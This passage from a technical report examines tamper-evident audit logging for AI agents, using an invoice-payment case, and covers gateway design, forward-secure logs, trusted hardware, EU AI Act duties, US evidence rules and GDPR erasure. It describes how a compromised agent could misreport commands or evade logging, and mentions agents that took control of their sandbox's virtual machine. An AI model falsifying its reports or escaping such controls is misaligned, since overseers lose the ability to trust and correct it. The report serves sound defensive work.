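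- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system was acting for the user. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

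For the payment agent, the reference monitor would be a gateway between the harness and the bank. The gateway would run where the agent's privileges don't reach and hold the only bank credentials, and the network would block every other route to the bank. If the gateway also records each request, its log by design covers every payment the agent makes. The supplier would still have to trust whoever runs the gateway.

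Such a gateway can be fairly small. Muruaga's test version has about 2,500 lines of code, but it also relies on a login system, an approval service and an evidence store, and the paper assumes that no attacker can compromise them.

Passing a security test isn't enough to show that the conditions hold. Anderson notes that when testers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown, because they may have missed something.

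### The Right to History kernel

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes a recorder for agents that run on a person's own computer. Agents submit their actions to a program called the PunkGo kernel, which handles each one as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent may perform this type of action on this target.
2. It calculates the action's cost and reserves that amount from the agent's limited budget.
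3. It checks the format of the submission and charges the cost.
4. It adds the event to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

The owner can also require human approval for certain actions. A rejected request still costs the agent 20% of the action's price, so the agent can't flood the owner with requests for free.

Zhang changed a stored event by bypassing the kernel, and the inclusion proof failed against the original root, as it should. In another test, an agent submitted 20 actions. The kernel recorded the 15 permitted ones and refused the other five without logging them. The log still met the paper's definition of completeness, which covers only permitted actions within the budget. But an investigator would want to know that the agent had tried five times to change protected files. The paper mentions logging refusals as an option, and most firms should probably turn it on.

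Commands are a bigger problem because the agent runs them itself and afterwards submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output to the kernel. The kernel checks the format of these values, but not whether they are accurate or whether the hashed content exists. A compromised agent could report a failed command as a success, and the kernel doesn't force it to report the command at all. So for commands, the kernel doesn't meet the condition that the monitor must always be invoked.

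Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim to have done. The paper leaves isolating the commands to other software and suggests comparing the agent's reports with the operating system's own trace of what ran.

The kernel is fast enough for one person's agents. On a desktop computer, it took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record read-only actions and about 1.3 milliseconds to record others, and it handled about 400 actions per second. Larger logs are a problem because the software loads every stored hash to build a proof. With 10,000 entries, a proof took 19 milliseconds, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would reach 100,000 entries in 100 days. Loading only the hashes each proof needs should fix this.

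### When the attacker controls the harness

A compromised harness can leave out entries or invent them, and its hash chain will still verify, as the tests by Dai and colleagues showed. The gateway therefore has to make its own record, and the order of its steps matters. For a payment, it could work like this:

1. The gateway gives the request a reference number and checks it against the firm's rules.
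2. It sends an entry with the full request to a log server on another machine.
3. The log server stores the entry and confirms that it has done so.
4. The gateway sends the instruction to the bank, with the reference number.
5. The gateway records the bank's reply.

The table shows what remains if the gateway crashes partway through.

| Crash | In the log | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | Nothing | No payment |
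| Between steps 3 and 4 | A request with no result | No payment |
| Between steps 4 and 5 | A request with no result | Probably a payment |

The log looks the same in the last two rows, so the firm has to ask the bank about the reference number before trying again. But no row has a payment without an entry. If the gateway recorded payments only afterwards, a crash between a payment and its recording would leave a payment with no entry.

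Under Muruaga's rule, the system allows each action only if it can produce evidence of that action. Gupta's receipts contain a hash of the result, so the service can sign them only after the tool has run. A firm that used these receipts for payments would also need an entry recorded before each payment.

A compromised harness can still send the gateway a false request, such as one for a payment that was not in the model's replies. The gateway would accurately record that the request came from the harness. Only a copy of the replies kept by a second writer would show whether they included the payment.

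### What should happen when recording fails?

If the gateway stops all payments when the log server goes down, a technical fault or an attacker who overloads the server can halt the firm's payments. If it lets payments continue without a complete record, an attacker can disable the server and then act unrecorded. The firm has to choose between these options in advance, because during an outage someone will be pressing for the payments to go out.

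Existing systems take different approaches. Muruaga's system refuses the action, while KYA, Quadri's governance system, keeps scoring agents and storing evidence when outside services such as its central collector are unreachable. This avoids interruptions, but KYA's core runs in the same process as the agent. If the firm also stores the evidence on the agent's machine, an attacker who takes over that machine during an outage may reach the only copy.

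Schneier and Kelsey describe a similar choice in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. A machine starting a new log sends a message to a trusted computer and waits for a reply. They suggest that a high-security system should do nothing until the reply arrives, while other systems may allow some actions in the meantime.

A payment firm could combine the two rules. Payments, deletions and external emails would wait until the log server confirmed the entry. The agent could keep reading invoices without confirmation for perhaps 15 minutes, while the gateway stored the entries to send later. If a payment couldn't wait, a person could make it through the bank's website, which keeps its own record. The rules have to be in the gateway's settings, where the agent can't change them.

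### When the attacker controls the whole machine

An attacker with administrator rights can replace the recorder and read any key in the machine's memory. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents gained this kind of control over the virtual machine around their sandbox. Zhang explicitly excludes such attackers, who could stop the kernel, edit its storage and rebuild the Merkle tree.

If the machine signs every entry with the same key, the thief can rewrite the whole log. *Forward security* means that stealing today's key doesn't help anyone forge yesterday's entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, each entry has its own key, and the machine calculates the next key by hashing the current one:

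kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

It then permanently deletes kᵢ. Recovering kᵢ from the next key would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible.

Each entry also gets a hash-chain value hᵢ, as in the invoice log, and a tag:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short value that nobody can calculate without the key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key, k₁, so it can calculate all the later keys and check every tag.

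Suppose an attacker takes over the machine while it is preparing entry 100. The machine has deleted the first 99 keys, and k₁₀₀ is in its memory.

| Entries | Keys needed to forge them | Does the attacker have the keys? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | k₁ to k₉₉ | No, the machine has deleted them |
| 100 | k₁₀₀ | Yes |
| 101 onwards | k₁₀₁ onwards | Yes, by hashing k₁₀₀ repeatedly |

If the attacker changes entry 50, the chain value h₅₀ and all the values after it change. The attacker would need new tags for entries 50 to 99 but has none of the keys for them, so the trusted machine will notice the change at its next check. From entry 100 onwards, the attacker can write anything and give it a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine then logs whatever the attacker wants.

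The attacker can also delete entries 90 to 99, but can't replace them without k₉₀ to k₉₉, so the gap remains. Cutting the log off after entry 89 doesn't work well either, because a properly closed log ends with a final message, and the attacker would need k₉₀ to add one there.

Forward security doesn't show when a break-in happened. An attacker who leaves the old entries alone and continues the log normally may leave no sign of the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey note that a careful attacker could also log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that the auditor trusts the false entries made in between. To know which entries predate the break-in, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the network provider's records.

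The method also requires the machine to delete its keys completely. On a virtual machine, a memory snapshot could preserve an old key, and anyone who found that key could forge every entry from the time of the snapshot onward.

*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first appeared in 1998) treats the problem more generally. It builds on random-number generators with forward security, which means that someone who steals a generator's current state still can't work out its earlier outputs. A system can use the generator's outputs as the changing keys for an audit log.

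Schneier and Kelsey also use the changing keys to keep entries secret. The machine derives a separate encryption key for each entry and deletes it after use, so an attacker can't read the old entries either. This is useful for agents because a complete log can contain whole tasks and personal data, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes as a high-value target.

### Sending entries to another machine

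Restoring deleted entries requires a copy on another machine or on storage that can't be erased. Schneier and Kelsey mention write-once discs and paper, and cite the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer to keep a record that an intruder couldn't delete.

If the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, it can send each entry as it is written. If not, the firm has to decide how often the two should be in contact, which Schneier and Kelsey describe as a setting the designer can adjust. A machine that attackers might take over every minute should send its entries at least that often. If the machine sends its entries every ten minutes and an attacker breaks in nine minutes after the last transfer, the attacker can destroy nine minutes of entries but, with forward security, can't rewrite them.

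Somebody also has to notice when entries stop arriving. The compromised machine can't be relied on to report this, so the receiving machine should raise the alarm. It can do so in these cases:

- A number in the sequence of entries is missing.
- No entry has arrived for five minutes, although the sender must write a short "still running" entry every minute.
- A payment request has had no result for ten minutes.

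Without the regular "still running" entries, the receiver couldn't tell a quiet agent from a broken connection. Ordinary network faults will also set off the alarm, so the firm has to choose limits that keep false alarms rare enough that staff don't ignore them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents use alerts on audit data to help them respond to incidents.

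### What secure hardware adds

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Intel's SGX and TDX are two examples. A recorder inside one could keep its signing key from an attacker who controls the rest of the machine.

An outsider also needs to know that the key really belongs to such a recorder. *Remote attestation* provides this evidence:

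1. The processor loads the recorder into the protected area and calculates its hash.
2. The recorder creates a signing key there and never lets it out.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the recorder's hash and its public key.
4. The auditor checks that the processor's signature traces back to the manufacturer, and that the hash matches the version of the recorder that people have reviewed.

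A valid receipt from that key shows that this exact program signed it. The auditor now has to trust the processor's design and the manufacturer's handling of its keys instead of the machine's administrator. A flaw in either could let someone forge the statement. The recorder also has to be free of serious bugs, which is easier to check if it is small.

Secure hardware doesn't make the recorder's input true, so if a compromised harness submits a false result, the recorder signs it. The administrator can also switch the machine off or replace the stored log with an older copy. Zhang therefore proposes combining the protected area with remote attestation and outside copies of the log's root. The paper leaves all of this to future work, so there are no measurements of how well it would protect an agent's log.

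A 2007 system by Chun and colleagues, cited by Zhang, suggests that even a very simple trusted component can help. It gave each computer in a group a small trusted memory that could only be added to, which made it hard for a faulty computer to send conflicting messages to different members. The group could keep working with up to half of its members faulty, up from a third without the memory, and ran about 4% slower.

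### When the operator is the attacker

The operator can control the gateway, the log server and all the keys. Forward security doesn't help if the operator also keeps k₁, because k₁ is enough to compute every later key. The supplier in the invoice case would need something that the firm can't change afterwards.

The KYA system in Quadri's paper relies on a trusted operator to hold the key, but the paper also says the system can detect a compromised operator who changes old records. Both can be true only if the two operators are different people, which a supplier can't confirm from outside.

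The outside checkpoints described earlier prevent the firm from quietly rewriting old entries. They work better if the firm commits to sending them at a set interval. Suppose its contract promises the supplier a checkpoint every hour, even when nothing has happened. If none arrives at 15:00, the supplier can ask about it that afternoon. Without a stated interval, a missing checkpoint might mean only that the agent had nothing to do.

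Schneier and Kelsey also describe a way for machines to check one another without a central witness. One machine sends its current chain value to another, which logs it and replies with its own value for the first machine to log. If the firm and its supplier did this after every invoice, neither could rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log.

None of this detects an operator who records a false entry from the start or leaves out a payment. To detect either, the supplier needs to compare the firm's record with the bank's.

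### Cost and delay

The measured costs are small, though the systems do different work on different computers, so the figures in the table aren't directly comparable.

| System | Measured cost or speed | Most powerful attacker it is designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga's authorization checks | Under 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of checks, on an otherwise idle computer | One that controls an agent or a tool server |
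| Zhang's kernel | About 0.7–1.3 milliseconds per action | One that controls an agent but not the computer |
| Gupta's receipts and monitors | Under 6.5% longer runs | One that controls an agent but not the signing service |
| Quadri's KYA | About 1,800 operations per second with 20 parallel workers | One that can change stored records but doesn't hold the key |

Strict rules may hinder agents more than the recording does. In Muruaga's tests, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other with the checks in place.

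Waiting for another machine to confirm each entry takes longer than writing it locally. If each confirmation takes 50 milliseconds, an agent that makes 20 payments a day loses one second a day, while a coding agent that makes 20,000 tool calls a day loses almost 17 minutes. It makes sense to wait before a payment or a deletion, but not before reading a file.

Anchoring in the background, as planned in *Agent Flight Recorder*, avoids the wait, but an action can then take effect before any outside evidence of it exists. For a payment that the bank can't reverse, a 50-millisecond wait seems worthwhile to have the evidence first.

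A slow recorder can miss entries under heavy use. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* argues that research has concentrated on making logs unchangeable, and asks whether they also stay complete and fast under real load. A thousand agents that each act once every two seconds produce 500 entries per second, more than Zhang's kernel can handle. The firm would have to slow the agents down, add more recorders or lose entries, so it should test the recorder at the highest rate it expects before relying on it.

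## What do law and courts require, and what happens when data must be erased?

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to produce logs that are kept for at least six months, but it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. A US court can admit an agent's log without deciding whether the entries are true. Data protection law may also require a firm to erase part of a log it designed to be permanent.

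### What the EU AI Act asks of logs

The logging duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These are systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or scoring people's creditworthiness, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III doesn't list paying a company's invoices, so the duties probably wouldn't cover the agent in the invoice case. They could cover it if the firm also used it to rank job applicants.

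Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, to monitor it after release
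- helping the *deployer*, who uses the system, to monitor its operation

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention the arguments of a tool call or the text the model received. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

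The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatically generated logs that they control. Article 19 sets out the provider's duty (reproduced in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), and Article 26(6) sets out the deployer's (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the invoice agent were high-risk, they would have to keep a log entry from 4 March until at least early September. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

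If the provider hosts the agent, it may hold the harness's log while the deployer holds only the log of its own payment gateway. Neither article requires the provider and deployer to compare these logs.

### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The new dates are in Article 113 of the Act and cover Articles 12, 19 and 26, whose wording stays the same. Sharif's logging draft of August 2026 still gives the old date.

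Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of any of these systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

The rules for products may also change before they apply. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some products if other EU product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery moves to its own regulation, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including the duty to keep logs.

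### Does the Act require tamper-evidence?

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't mention hashes, signatures or outside copies. A text file that the deployer can edit could meet their wording if it records the right events. Racioppi argues that what matters under Article 12 is whether somebody other than the operator can verify that the log is complete and unchanged. That's a sensible goal for a log, but it goes beyond the article's text.

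Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter their use or performance. This gives a provider some reason to protect the log from intruders, but not from the firm that owns it.

For some systems, the EU's AI Office can order a company to retain data, and can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The risk of a fine may discourage a company from editing its log, but the AI Office would have to discover the edit before it could impose one.

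Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. Their late arrival was one of the reasons EU lawmakers gave for postponing the duties. Two logging standards are on the way:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached its final draft. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as "under publication", in final production steps that can take up to seven weeks. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body, lists the European version as a final draft.
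- prEN 18229-1 is a separate European standard at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft went out on 28 May 2026 for enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The planned publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

A provider that follows a *harmonised* standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, which it hasn't yet done for prEN 18229-1.

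### How a US court would treat the invoice log

Suppose the supplier sues the firm in a US federal court, and the firm offers its log entry of 4 March as evidence that it paid. The firm must first authenticate the log under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the firm claims it is. For output from a computer system, the firm can do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results.

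Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace live testimony on this point. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, where the certifier usually shows that the hashes of the copy and the original match. Under both rules, the firm must notify the supplier in advance and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

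A hash chain is most useful for showing that the log hasn't changed since the firm recorded it. For the certificate under Rule 902(13), somebody also has to explain why the harness records events accurately. That would be difficult for a harness like SWE-agent, which leaves some tool calls out of its saved records.

According to the official notes to Rule 902(13), certifying a computer's output establishes only that the output came from the computer, not that it is accurate. The supplier could still argue that the harness logged a payment the bank never made, and the jury could agree.

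The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. But the federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so purely automatic records usually are not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay. It treated possible machine errors as a question of authentication.

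People's statements in the log need an exception to the hearsay rule. Rule 803(6) admits business records if someone with knowledge made them, or supplied the information, at about the time of the event. The business must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A manager's approval of invoice 123 could qualify. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that the record's source, or the way it was prepared, makes it untrustworthy.

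The supplier's email is harder to use as evidence because an outsider wrote it. Copying it into a business log doesn't make its contents the firm's own knowledge. The firm could offer it to show what the agent had received, whether or not the email was true. To prove that the supplier had changed banks, the firm would need another hearsay exception or other evidence, such as the supplier's bank records.

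Text written by a language model fits these rules badly. If the log contains the model's sentence "supplier confirmed the change by phone", the hearsay rule may not apply because the model isn't a person. But the sentence may be false, and nobody can cross-examine the model about it.

Proposed Rule 707 addresses part of this problem. It would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet that standard. The court could admit the evidence only if it was based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

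The proposed rule would probably matter more for an agent's judgment that an email was "93% likely to be genuine" than for a log entry recording a transfer. The federal rules committee published the proposal in August 2025, and the comment period ended on 16 February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and under the normal timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027, even if approved at every stage.

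### What EU law presumes about timestamps and ledgers

The EU's eIDAS Regulation requires courts to presume that a *qualified* timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data it covers has not changed. Anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise. A timestamp is qualified if it comes from a provider that meets the regulation's requirements and is under official supervision.

If the firm had obtained a qualified timestamp on 4 March for the latest hash in its log, a court would presume that the hash existed at the stated time. The hash chain would then show that the earlier entries also existed by then. The presumption wouldn't cover whether the entries were true, so a false payment record could still have a reliable date. Racioppi plans to add qualified timestamps to Mandato's checkpoints to gain this presumption.

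Since its 2024 revision, the regulation has also covered electronic ledgers. Courts presume that the records in a qualified ledger are unchanged and in the correct chronological order. Only qualified providers can create and manage such a ledger, so neither the firm's own hash chain nor an ordinary public blockchain gets this presumption. A court can't reject either one just because it is electronic or unqualified, but the firm would have to prove that the records are reliable.

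In the US, Vermont has a similar presumption for blockchain records. Its statute expressly excludes the truthfulness of their contents.

### Erasing data from a permanent log

Suppose the email of 2 March contains the name and mobile number of a bookkeeper at the supplier, and she later asks the firm to erase them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The firm normally has one month to respond.

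The right to erasure has exceptions. The firm can keep data that it needs for a legal claim, so it may be able to keep the email while the dispute over invoice 123 continues. It can also keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, such as accounting records. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period is a weaker reason to refuse erasure, because Articles 19 and 26 explicitly make it subject to data protection law.

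If no exception applies, the firm has to find every copy. Copies may be in the mailbox, old versions of the agent's memory, the context snapshot from 2 March, the second writer's ledger and the backups. Erasing an entry from a hash-chained log also breaks the chain, because the next hash depends on the erased text.

A *salted commitment* avoids this by keeping the text out of the log. The firm generates a random salt s for the email m, and logs only

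c = H(s ‖ m)

The email and the salt stay in separate, erasable storage. The firm can prove what the email contained by revealing both, so that an auditor can recalculate c. To erase the email, the firm deletes both. This doesn't change the log, so its hashes still match.

With a 16-byte salt, someone who guessed the email's exact text would still have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts to confirm the guess. At a trillion attempts per second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years. But this protection disappears if a backup still contains the salt.

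Another method is to encrypt the text, put the encrypted version in the log and keep the key elsewhere. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable without changing the log. With one key per person, the firm could erase all of the bookkeeper's data by destroying that key, but an email about two people would need separately encrypted parts. The encrypted text also stays in the log, so it would be readable again if somebody kept a copy of the key or later broke the encryption.

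A *deletion marker* replaces an entry the firm has already written. In Sharif's format, the marker keeps the entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry, and adds the date and reason for deletion. It also stores the original entry's hash. If this hash matches the one in the next entry, a checker can accept the gap. In a Merkle tree, the other entries can be checked without a special rule, because their proofs use only the erased entry's hash.

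A dishonest employee could replace the record of the payment to NEW-7731 with the marker "erased under GDPR". The stored hash would still fit the chain, but nobody could check whether the missing entry had contained personal data. Any signature on the original wouldn't verify against the marker, because it covered the deleted text. The firm should add a new signed entry naming who approved the deletion. It should also keep payment amounts and company account numbers outside the part of a record that staff can erase.

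### Why a plain hash may still be personal data

Someone may be able to guess the personal data behind a plain hash, as with the account numbers in receipts. The same email address also always gives the same hash, so anyone can see which entries concern the same person, even without knowing the name.

Sharif's draft has this problem. It allows a plain hash of an action's full content, called a *content fingerprint*, and recommends keeping the hash after the content is deleted as proof that the content existed. The draft claims the marker removes all personal data, but it also tells firms to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form". If the content is short or predictable, the fingerprint could reveal what the firm was supposed to erase.

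In 2014, the joint working party of European data protection authorities classified hashing as *pseudonymisation*, which makes it harder to link data to a person but doesn't make the data anonymous. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, published blockchain guidelines for consultation in April 2025. In them, the Board says that encrypted or hashed personal data is generally still personal, and advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It also doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply.

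The French authority, CNIL, was somewhat more encouraging in 2018. It recommended putting commitments, or hashes made with a secret key, on a blockchain rather than readable text. It accepted that deleting the secret values comes close to erasure, but left open whether this fully meets the legal duty.

Whether the hash is personal data also depends on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who has it, because that depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the person. The hash is probably personal data for the firm, which still has the email, but probably not for a witness that stores only the root of the whole log. Once every copy of the email and its salt is gone, the firm has a good argument that the remaining hash is anonymous, though regulators haven't confirmed this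 as a general rule.

### What the firm can still prove about invoice 123

The table covers a case in which the firm logged a salted commitment to the email, sent a checkpoint to a witness that evening, and later erased the email and the salt everywhere. In this case, the separate note contains only the company's account details, so the firm could keep it.

| Claim | Before erasure | After erasure |
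|---|---|---|
| The log contained an entry for this email by the evening of 2 March | Provable | Provable |
| The agent's note named account NEW-7731 | Provable | Provable from the stored note and its hash |
| €4,800 went to NEW-7731 on 4 March | Provable with the bank's record | Provable with the bank's record |
| The email promised a phone call from the finance director | Provable | No longer provable from the firm's records |
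| The email came from an address that didn't belong to the supplier | Provable | No longer provable from the firm's records |
| A copy that someone produces later matches the original email | Provable | Not provable, because the salt is gone |

A plain hash would have kept the last claim provable, because anyone could hash the new copy and compare the two hashes. But the same test would let anyone check a guess about the erased text.

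An outside auditor can preserve some findings by reading email 8812 before it is deleted. The auditor could sign a statement that the email promised a confirmation call and came from a domain the supplier didn't own, without naming the bookkeeper. Later readers would have to trust the auditor, because they could no longer check the email.
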